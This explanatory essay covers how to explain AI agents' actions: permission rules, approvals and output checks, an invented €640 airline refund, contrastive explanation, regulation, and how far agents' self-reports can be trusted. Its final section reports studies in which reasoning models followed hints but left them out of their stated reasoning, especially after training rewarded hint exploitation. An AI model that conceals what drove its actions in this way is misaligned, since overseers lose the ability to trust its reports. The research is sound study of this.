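# Explaining what an AI agent did, and why it did not do something else

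## The checks an agent passes through and the questions people ask about them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office tasks, often without a person watching every step. When an agent finishes, stops or returns something unexpected, the people involved ask why, and often they ask why they did not get the result they expected. A customer may ask where the money is, and an engineer may ask why a command failed.

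Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to answer such questions. It developed around systems that take one input and return one output, such as a model that reports whether a scan shows a tumour. An agent takes many steps, and a rule, another model or a person can stop it at several of them, so a good part of explaining an agent is explaining what stopped it.

### Agents, workflows and run records

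A tool call is an agent's request for software to do something, such as run a command or issue a refund. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software carries it out and returns a result, which the model reads before writing another request or a final answer. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes most agents as little more than this loop. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent more broadly, counting the memory, the tools and the loop itself as parts of it, with the language model as its reasoning engine. Under either definition, an explanation needs to treat the model and the software around it separately, because the software lets a request through or refuses it.

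A workflow is a fixed or partly fixed sequence of steps in which agents, ordinary software and people take part. Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents by who sets the path. Programmers set a workflow's path in code, while an agent's model directs its own steps and tool use. Many systems mix the two. For example, an airline might fix the order of the main steps (find the booking, pay the refund, write to the customer) but let an agent choose how to find the booking. Someone who asks why a fixed step came next can find the reason in the code. The model chose the other steps, and its reasons are harder to determine.

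A run is one pass through such a system, from the first request to the last message. The run record, which engineers call a trace, is the stored sequence of actions, tool results and check decisions from that run. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) says that a raw record typically holds the agent's actions, its tool calls and their outputs, timestamps, an identifier for each call and various intermediate states. Some of the records in the paper's experiments, together with the instructions to the model that summarised them, exceeded 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), so no customer and few supervisors will read them.

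### Three kinds of check

A check is any point where something other than the agent allows, stops or holds back a step. Most checks are permission rules, approvals or output checks.

A permission rule applies to a tool call before the call runs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes three kinds. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes the software prompt the user for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the use. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule for the same tool. According to the documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules rather than the model, so instructions in a prompt can influence what the model attempts but not what the software permits. When an agent has failed to do something, either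 it never tried or the software refused, and different people can fix those two problems.

An approval holds a tool call until it is approved or rejected. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers who build agents, describes how this works. Instead of making the call, the software records an interruption and returns the list of pending calls with a saved state of the run. The application approves or rejects each call, and the run resumes from the saved state. This can happen hours later and still count as the same run. The guide allows "a person or policy" to make the decision, so an "approved" entry in a run record does not on its own prove that a human looked at the request.

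An output check tests a draft result before anyone uses or sends it. In OpenAI's software, the check runs only for the agent that produces the final output, so it doesn't cover text passed between agents earlier in a workflow. Anthropic describes a related loop in which one model call writes a draft and another evaluates it and returns feedback. Rejection is normal in such a loop, and the recipient normally sees only the accepted draft.

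Any of these checks may be made by a written rule, a classifier, a second model or a person. A written rule is a fixed condition, such as an amount above a limit. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone with access can read it. A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a few set categories. According to Anthropic's documentation, a classifier makes the routine permission decisions in Claude Code's "auto mode" and blocks calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, though deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply first. A second model is a language model instructed to judge what the agent has received or produced. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a second model decides whether a customer is asking for help with maths homework and returns a yes or no with a few words of reasoning. The surrounding code acts only on the yes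 or no, but the reasoning is available to anyone who wants to explain the block. A person can consider things that no rule mentions, and may leave no reason for the decision.

### An invented example: the €640 refund

The following case is invented, but its setting is realistic enough. Anthropic names customer support, including refunds, as one of two especially promising uses of agents.

On Monday a customer asks an airline's agent for a refund of €640. The agent tries to export the whole customer table to find the booking. A deny rule blocks the export, so the agent finds the booking with a narrower search. Refunds over €500 need a supervisor's approval, so the workflow requests it at 09:12, and the airline issues the refund at 14:30. The agent promises the money within 24 hours in its first draft reply. An output check rejects that draft because bank processing takes 5 to 10 working days.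 The agent writes a second draft, and the airline sends it.

| Check | What it applies to | Who or what can decide | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | A tool call, before it runs | A written rule; in some systems a classifier or second model also decides | A deny rule blocks the export of the customer table |
| Approval | A tool call, held until a decision arrives | A person; sometimes a written policy | A refund of €640 exceeds the €500 limit and needs a supervisor |
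| Output check | A draft result, before use or sending | A written rule, a classifier, a second model or a person | The check rejects the promise of money within 24 hours |

The customer sees almost none of this. They make a request, wait more than five hours and receive one message.

### Why-questions, why-not questions and foils

A why-question, such as "Why did the agent search by a narrower route?", asks for the reasons behind something that happened. A why-not question, such as "Why did the agent not export the table?", asks why something else did not happen. The foil is the outcome that the person expected but that did not happen. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between what happened and the foil.

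People often leave the foil unspoken, and the right answer depends on it. A customer who asks why the refund went out at 14:30 could mean either of two things. They may have expected it straight away, as with a small refund, in which case the answer is that €640 is above the €500 limit and a supervisor had to approve it. Or they may be comparing it with an earlier large refund that took an hour. The limit applied to both large refunds, so it cannot explain the difference, and the answer must lie in what happened after 09:12.

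Before agents became widespread, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) found in *Questioning the AI* that product teams had trouble with questions of this kind. The researchers interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each, asking them to choose an AI product they had worked on and list the questions its users would ask. The practitioners then went through a set of cards with typical questions, based on a catalogue of what existing explanation techniques could answer. The catalogue had nine categories, including how the system works overall, why it gave a particular result, why it did not give another, and what would have changed the result. The interviews yielded 607 relevant passages and 170 user questions, of which the catalogue covered 124. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 questions because they did not generalise to AI products. The rest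 included questions about how a system changes over time and what its terms mean.

Questions about a particular result came up for every product, and the practitioners often ranked them first. Users tended to ask them when a result differed from what they had expected, so "why?" frequently also meant "why not?" The techniques available to the practitioners answered the first question but not the second. One practitioner worked on a tool that predicted clothing sales. Using a standard technique, she could find out that a garment would not sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Liao and colleagues say this problem arises because the outcome the user has in mind is often not available to the model.

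The study is limited because its questions came from designers at one company reporting on their users, and most of the products supported analysis or decisions with high stakes. The researchers also put "why" and "why not" on a single card to save time, so the high ranking applies to the pair and does not show how much of the demand was for "why not". The study's catalogue lists several contrastive techniques from the research literature, but commercial products had rarely adopted them.

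When an agent has checks, some why-not questions become easier to answer than the corresponding why-questions. When the deny rule blocks the export, the run record can include the foil as a refused tool call, and the rule is the reason for the refusal. It is harder to explain why the agent tried to export the whole customer table, because no rule required it to. Why-not questions are still difficult when the foil exists only in somebody's head, as with the customer who was expecting the money within the hour and never wrote that down.

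### Explaining one prediction and explaining a run

The technique that fell short on the boot-cut garment belongs to a family called feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it pushed the output one way or the other. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, considers every combination of parts present and absent (2ⁿ combinations for n parts) and averages the difference each part makes. This works for the words of a job advertisement, because a model can still classify the text with any word missing. Zhu and colleagues argue that it doesn't work for the components of an agent, because without the component that reads the input, the later ones have nothing to work on, so most combinations have no meaningful score. The steps of the refund run depend on one another in the same way, since without the search there is no booking to refund.

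They also argue that a mistake can cause a failure several steps later. An agent may misread something at one step, reason from the mistake two steps later, choose the wrong tool two steps after that, and fail only at the seventh step. An explanation of the seventh step can be accurate and still miss the cause. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of single predictions with explanations of agent runs. For single predictions, the researchers trained two models to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT posts, then tested whether the ranking of influential words held steady when they altered the data slightly. It did for the simpler model, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an unchanged ranking), but was less stable for a small neural network, at 0.61. They studied agents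 partly on a benchmark of 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking and cancelling flights. GPT-5, a language model, was given the record of each run, but not whether it had succeeded, and marked which of six requirements the agent had violated. Runs in which the agent failed to keep a consistent picture of the state of the task succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 73.5% for the others, a relative drop of 49%, which is the paper's headline figure.

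To compare the two approaches, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP gave a sensible ranking of which requirements mattered most across all runs, but it could not show where any particular run had gone wrong, as the marks made directly from the run records could. The set-up partly guarantees this outcome, since six marks per run contain no information about individual steps. The sample is also small. By the paper's own rates, only 16 of the 50 runs violated the consistency requirement, and its tables disagree on whether 28 or 31 runs succeeded, so the percentages deserve little weight. Whatever the exact percentages, SHAP had nothing to rank until a model had gone through the run records.

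People may also ask who acted during a run, a question that rarely comes up with a single prediction. In their position paper *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) observe that people now need to know what actions a system took as well as how it produced an output. They add that people may be unable to tell whether an outcome reflects the agent's decision, a subordinate agent's decision, or the influence of an outside tool or data source. The refund customer is in this position and may well blame the agent for a wait that began with the airline's own €500 limit.

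People can answer such questions afterwards only from what the run record contains. Vineis and colleagues stress that their method cannot explain anything missing from the record. If the airline's software had stored successful tool calls and dropped the refused ones, readers of the record would see the agent start with a narrow search and would not learn that it had first requested the whole customer table.

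## What an explanation must contain

Even with a complete run record, someone has to choose which facts to include in an explanation. The refund run contains a blocked export, a search, an approval, a payment and two drafts, but a customer who asks about the wait needs only a few of these facts. Research on how people explain things to each other helps most with this choice, and two sets of official guidance, one American and one British, add further requirements.

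### How people explain things to one another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought that AI researchers relied too much on their own intuitions about good explanations, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He highlights four findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes, chosen from many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, so a good answer depends on what the listener already knows.

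Comparing two cases reduces the number of causes an explanation must include. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that someone can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing every cause, because they only need to understand the difference between the cases. The airline's payment software, the customer's bank details and the supervisor's working day all contributed to a payment at 14:30, but a customer who compares it with a small refund needs to hear only about the €500 limit.

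Miller takes the idea of explanation as conversation mainly from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who separates two jobs. The explainer first works out why the event happened and then closes a gap in another person's knowledge. Hilton argues that the second job follows the maxims of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed:

- Quality: say nothing that you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
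- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Some of the evidence for these maxims comes from experiments on irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Participants who also received irrelevant details about him made less extreme predictions in both directions. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study when the researchers said they had picked the details at random. People apparently assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. This evidence is indirect because the participants were predicting grades, not judging explanations. Still, a refund customer who reads about a blocked export could easily conclude that it caused the delay.

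Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, used Miller's findings and Grice's maxims to design a program that explains the choices of a nurse-scheduling agent. The agent is a logic program with no language model. It works under 20 written policies and incurs penalty points for breaking them, such as 3 for ignoring a nurse's preference and 5 plus the number of missing nurses for understaffing a shift. When someone asks about an assignment, the program examines a schedule without it and reports the undesirable event that would have followed. The program can take its reasons from the penalties. A language model has no list of penalties for its own choices, so the approach suits written checks better than it suits the model's behaviour between them.

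### What the official guidance adds

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Its intended audience should be able to understand them, and they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its answer. The principle on correctness roughly requires explanations to be faithful, meaning that they name what actually produced the outcome and not just something plausible. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can decide correctly and still give a false account of how it did so.

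The British guidance comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute. They published it in May 2020, and SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) points out that it is not a statutory code. In one part of it, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, they distinguish six types of explanation:

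- rationale: the reasons for the decision
- responsibility: who develops and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- data: which data went into the decision, and how
- fairness: how the organisation avoids bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- safety and performance: how the organisation keeps the system accurate, secure and reliable
- impact: what the decision means for the person and for society

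Each type has a process side, about how the organisation designed and governs the system, and an outcome side, about the particular case.

Both documents predate the widespread use of agents. The ICO's guidance is mainly about organisations that use a model's output to decide something about one person. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its explanation. Neither document covers a run in which an agent does some things and leaves others undone. Adapting the research and the guidance to such a run gives nine elements: the outcome, the step that determined it, who or what decided, the rule and the facts that met it, the difference from what the person expected, the evidence and its source, what remains unknown, what the person can do next, and who is accountable for the decision.

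### The outcome and the step that settled it

The outcome includes everything the agent changed. A model that scores a loan application produces one result, but an agent may have changed several things before it stopped. Suppose the airline's agent cancels a customer's flight and a check then holds back the refund. The message "Your refund is awaiting approval" would be true, but the customer could still turn up at the airport expecting a seat. An explanation therefore has to distinguish the steps that finished, those half finished and those that never began. Otherwise someone may repeat a finished step and pay the same refund twice. Jang and Sundar ask for similar information in their "action-process explanations", which cover how the system interpreted the goal, what it planned, which steps it carried out with which tools, and what it produced along the way.

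The step that settled the outcome is the one after which the result would have stayed the same unless somebody intervened. In the refund run, the approval determined when the payment could go out. This step often comes before the one where the trouble became visible. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a misreading causes a failure several steps later. If the explanation names only the last step, an engineer will repair a tool that worked correctly, and the same failure will return.

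### Who decided, and on what grounds

An explanation should identify whether a written rule, a classifier, a second model or a person made the decision, because the reader's options depend on it. A supervisor can reconsider a case, but a written rule gives the same answer until somebody changes it. Vague descriptions also mislead people about how carefully anyone considered the case. Jang and Sundar warn that people may trust a result more because several agents agreed on it, or because an agent is labelled a specialist. The agents may agree only because they share assumptions. "Three agents reviewed your claim" can therefore sound like a panel of independent experts when a single model did all the reviewing.

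The grounds are the rule and the facts that triggered it. For the refund, these are the €500 limit and the amount of €640. A message such as "This request is against our policy" includes neither. According to the ICO, people need the reasoning so they can judge whether it is flawed and argue against it, and they need the data so they can notice a wrong or missing input. If the booking had really cost €460 and the software had misread the amount, the customer could catch the mistake only if the explanation included the €640 figure.

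If a classifier or a second model made the decision, there may be no exact rule to quote. The explanation can instead give the model's instructions, the material it received and its decision. A score alone is a poor substitute. Miller reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless they include a cause, and a writer told that "messages like this usually fail the check" does not know what to correct.

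The explanation should also state how the case differs from the foil. If the person has not named one, Miller suggests comparing the case with what normally happens, which for many refund customers is probably an immediate payment. Phillips and colleagues cite research that seems to point in another direction, in which people understood why a system did something more easily than why it did not do something else. The conflict is mostly about wording, since "Your refund went to a supervisor because it was over €500" describes what did happen and still contains the contrast with small refunds. A wrong guess about the foil is a bigger problem, because the €500 limit does not explain the difference to customers who have an earlier large refund in mind.

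### The evidence and the gaps

An explanation should tell the reader where each important fact comes from. Grice's maxim of quality rules out claims without sufficient evidence, and readers will often want to see that evidence. Miller cites Antaki and Leudar, who found that most statements people make in explanations back up a claim. A payment time from the bank software, a note from the supervisor and a self-report (what the agent says when later asked why it acted as it did) are different kinds of evidence, and the self-report is the most doubtful.

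The wording can also imply evidence that nobody has. Bertram Malle and colleagues, whose work Miller reviews, compare two ways of explaining why a woman went back into her house. A speaker who says that her key is inside seems to share her belief. Adding "she thinks" leaves open whether the speaker agrees. Similarly, "The agent promised the money within 24 hours because refunds take a day" makes the airline appear to agree with a claim that its own output check rejected. "The agent assumed that refunds take a day" avoids this, but it is a claim about the model that also needs evidence.

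Mistakes in an official-sounding explanation may be hard to undo. Dodd and Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. Participants trusted the bystander more and later recalled false details implied in the bystander's account as facts, even when they had originally seen the correct details. The experiment does not establish whether readers would treat an automated message from a company as neutral or self-interested.

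An explanation should also include what remains unknown. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a bird-identification system given a blurred photograph can report that it found a bird but that the image is too poor to tell the species. Their principle concerns a system's answers, but it applies equally well to explanations. The refund record contains no reason for the five hours between the approval request and the payment. Unless the airline admits this, the customer will think the €500 limit explains the whole wait, or an employee will guess at a plausible reason, such as heavy demand. Jang and Sundar add that uncertainty can build up over many steps, because a later step may rely on an unverified assumption from an earlier one. They want systems to show where a result is most likely to be unreliable, for example because an agent found few sources.

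### The next step and the person who answers

According to the ICO, people use the reasons for a decision either to challenge it or to change something to get a better result next time. The explanation should make clear which of these is possible and how to do it. An engineer whose agent could not export a table may be able to use a narrower search. A customer whose payment is on its way can only wait, and it helps to know until when. People who aren't given a next step tend to repeat the same request, which will fail again if a fixed rule blocks it.

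The person who answers for a decision is often not the one who made it. A written rule sent the €640 refund to a supervisor, and the manager who set the limit answers for that decision. The ICO asks organisations to give people direct contact with the role or team that reviews decisions, and to tell them how long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider. It does not expect organisations to name an individual. It also recommends that at least one person involved in the review should have implemented the original decision. That person knows the case, though a customer might prefer a reviewer with no stake in it. Without a contact, the customer can only dispute the decision with the agent, which cannot change the limit.

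### Completeness against brevity

An explanation with all nine elements can be a page long, and the sources disagree about how much of it the reader should get. Miller's survey mostly favours selecting some of the causes, since people rarely expect a complete list, but it also describes a study that supports completeness. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it identified all the underlying causes), then asked them why the system had recommended the songs. Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best understanding but took more effort. Complete but partly incorrect explanations also helped, and participants found them more worth the effort but trusted them less. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification.

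Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, and they recommended that explanations be sound, be complete, and not overwhelm the user. Miller notes that the third principle conflicts with the first two. The participants in Kulesza's study were learning how a recommender worked so that they could correct it, and an engineer who maintains an agent is in a similar position. A customer asking about a refund has one question and may never use the agent again, so the case for giving that customer a complete explanation is much weaker.

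Phillips and colleagues think that how much an explanation should contain depends on the situation. Their example is a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It doesn't explain why forecasters issued the warning, which they consider appropriate because many people have to understand it and act fast. Someone debugging a system has more time and may need a long account of its internal steps. Jang and Sundar complain that the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT shows more steps as it works than users can review. They suspect, but did not measure, that this burden makes people less willing to oversee the agent at all.

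A more serious disagreement is about truth. Miller argues that if the goal is to gain people's trust, simplicity, generality and coherence should count alongside likelihood or even above it. He cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which either one disease or several could explain a patient's symptoms. Participants preferred the single disease, and many still did when given figures that made the combination more likely. If people judge explanations of an agent's decisions in the same way, they will often prefer a simple false explanation to a complicated true one, so a reader's satisfaction does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Phillips and colleagues accept that a simple explanation may leave out detail, but they make accuracy a separate requirement, which is the safer position when explaining an agent's run.

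A writer can shorten an explanation by leaving out causes that are irrelevant to the question, as long as what remains does not suggest a false one. The customer's explanation can omit the blocked export, because it came before the request for approval and had nothing to do with the wait that followed. It must still include the supervisor's unexplained five-hour delay. The omitted details remain in the run record for anyone who asks for more.

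### The legal minimum

Where a decision affects a person, the law sets a minimum. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

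The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it disclosed a score that suggested very good credit. A court-appointed expert in Austria thought she should receive much more: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. To let her verify this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

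The CJEU required a fuller explanation than the company had given, but in a different form from the expert's list. A company must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a way that lets the person understand which data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement, but a company cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complex. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must legally be faithful to the real assessment. If the operator refused the woman on the basis of a different assessment from the one Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed, the company must explain how it arrived at the real one. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty slightly more broadly, to include how the company used the data.

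The CJEU said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A lender might write, for example, that it would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been €200 a month higher. The Court treats this kind of contrastive explanation as one acceptable method but does not require it.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The same procedure applies when the explanation contains other people's personal data.

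These GDPR rights cover only some of an agent's decisions. The regulation mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, and an agent that does either would be covered. The rights can still apply when there is a human at the end of the workflow. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it grants or refuses a contract. The same reasoning could cover a second model's recommendation if staff nearly always follow it. A blocked export or a rejected draft normally has no significant effect on anybody. In the refund run, a supervisor made the decision, and a five-hour delay would hardly count as significant. An automatic refusal to pay a large refund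 would be a closer case.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The old rule prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with narrow exceptions, while the new ones are more permissive but require safeguards. These include a duty to give people information about significant decisions, according to the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*. The ICO's consultation draft of 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement. A supervisor who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it may therefore not count as meaningful involvement. Vaswani and Leiu (2026), in *Automated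 decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, report that regulations taking effect on 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of AI as well as automatic ones. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU's 2026 Omnibus changed the timetable for high-risk systems, so the amended text is the one to check for the date.

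US law is stricter about reasons when a lender refuses credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the specific principal reasons, at least on request. It is not enough to cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This applies whether an agent, an older scoring model or a loan officer made the decision. The duty is in the regulation itself, so it would still apply if the regulator withdrew its separate guidance on algorithms.

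Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the nine elements. It applies to services that store users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces, when they remove or demote content, stop payments or suspend an account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. The service must tell the user what it has restricted, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or contract term applies and why, and how to seek redress. This duty applies when an agent moderates posts, whether or not a person confirms its decisions. But the article does not require an account of half-finished steps, which an agent's user may need most.

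### What each reader needs

The same event can have several true explanations, and people choose among them according to the listener. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The researchers told them that their listener knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants explained the assault mainly with causes they thought the listener did not know.

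An explanation of an agent's run has at least four kinds of reader: the user who started the agent, the person affected by the result, the approver who decides whether a step may go ahead, and the auditor who checks afterwards whether the whole arrangement works. In the refund run, the customer is both the user and the affected person. If an airline employee had started the agent, these would be two people with different questions.

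| Reader | Typical question | What the explanation should put first | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Has the task finished, and do I need to do anything? | The outcome, half-finished steps and the next step | The refund is waiting for approval, and a second request could cause a double payment |
| Affected person | Why did I get this result, and can I challenge it? | The rule and facts, the difference from what they expected, and who answers | €640 is over the €500 limit |
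| Approver | What will happen if I approve or reject this? | The proposed action, the facts behind it, what is unknown and whether anyone can undo it | The airline will pay €640 for this booking |
| Auditor | Did the checks work as intended, here and in other runs? | Every step, who or what decided it, the rule in force at the time and the source of each fact | The agent first tried to export the whole customer table |

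The approver needs the explanation before the agent acts, so it describes the proposed change instead of the outcome, and the next step is the choice between approving and rejecting. Jang and Sundar argue that users would also benefit from having the plan explained before the agent carries it out, especially when mistakes have serious consequences, because they could then correct a misunderstanding of what they wanted. The approver also has to support later explanations by recording the reasons for their decision. According to the ICO, when a person contributes meaningfully to a decision, the organisation must explain to the affected individual how and why that person reached their judgement, which it cannot do if the approver leaves no reasons.

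Readers also differ in what they are allowed to see. Phillips and colleagues note that one explanation may reveal little about a proprietary system, while several together can expose how it works. An auditor might therefore receive the exact settings of a fraud classifier, while a customer receives only the facts that counted against the payment. Where the GDPR right to an explanation applies, however, the company cannot decide on its own to withhold the settings as a trade secret.

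### The refund explained in full

The customer asks why the money did not go out immediately, as it does with small refunds. The airline could send the following answer, with the bracketed labels removed:

> We sent your refund to your bank at 14:30 on Monday, but it may not have reached your account yet *(outcome)*. The payment waited at the approval stage *(step that settled it)* until a supervisor approved it *(who decided)*. Refunds over €500 need this approval, and yours was €640 *(rule and facts)*. We pay refunds of €500 or less without it *(difference)*. These details come from our record of your request *(evidence)*, which does not show why approval took so long *(unknown)*. The money may take up to 10 working days to arrive, and you can reply to this message if it has not arrived by then *(next step)*. Our refunds manager is responsible for the approval rule and can review your case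 *(who answers)*.

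## How far an agent's own account of its reasons can be trusted

The airline got its answer from a run record. Asking the agent is quicker, and it is sometimes the only option because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, few deployed systems keep detailed logs of their reasoning and intermediate states. An agent almost always gives an answer when asked why it did something, and the answer usually sounds reasonable.

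Suppose an engineer asks the airline's agent why it tried to export the whole customer table. The agent can offer three different things:

- a report of a recorded event, such as "A deny rule blocked my export", which the engineer can compare with the run record
- reasoning stated before the act, such as "I need the booking, so I will export the customer table and search it", if the model wrote this before it requested the export
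- a self-report, such as "I wanted the whole table because a name search might have missed a misspelt surname", which the model wrote only after the engineer asked

An agent may put all three into one sentence in the same confident tone. The engineer can't tell them apart without reading what the model wrote before the export.

### Why a self-report is new text

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it runs a calculation over the preceding text, which produces many numbers, called activations, in every layer of the model. Those activations determine what comes next, so they were the immediate cause of the export request. When the engineer asks about the request later, the model has no stored list of reasons to look up. The software gives it the conversation so far with the question added at the end, and the model runs a new calculation to continue that text.

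How much of the old calculation survives depends on the software. Within one session, the software usually caches some intermediate results for the earlier text, and the model uses them as it continues. Those results are gone if someone has restarted the agent, if the software has replaced a long history with a summary, or if a different model answers the question. The model then has only the text, like anyone else who reads the transcript.

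Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the training data contain many demonstrations of people examining their own thoughts. A model can imitate these to write a convincing explanation of its reasons, whether or not it has any access to its own workings.

People also give reasons that were not the real ones. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence for this in 1977. In one of their experiments, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They explained the choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of them denied that the position had mattered. They were sincere but did not know the true reason, so more questioning would not have revealed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on agents, cites this work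 when discussing whether a model's reasoning reflects its inner states.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Stated reasoning has a clear advantage over a self-report because it comes before the act and could have influenced it. Researchers have tested whether it also mentions what actually influenced the result.

In an early test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice problems with worked examples. In some versions, they arranged the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new problems, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

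Those models had no special training in reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that do. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering. They asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which builds on the experiment, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not a sign that the model is being open. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more often but mentioned them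 in under 2% of cases.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He gave them 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. By its judgment, the reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses explained very little of the difference.

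These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Judging the same 10,276 cases in a different way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. It would therefore be a mistake to tell a customer or an auditor that a model's reasoning is "75% faithful". Even the best model in Young's main analysis failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten, and a reader can't tell from the reasoning alone which cases those are.

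How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of the cases where it changed their answer, and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. When the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was only 35.5%. Opinions and earlier answers are common in the material an agent works from. If a supervisor writes "probably a duplicate claim" in the booking file, the agent may reject the claim because of that note but mention only the dates in its explanation.

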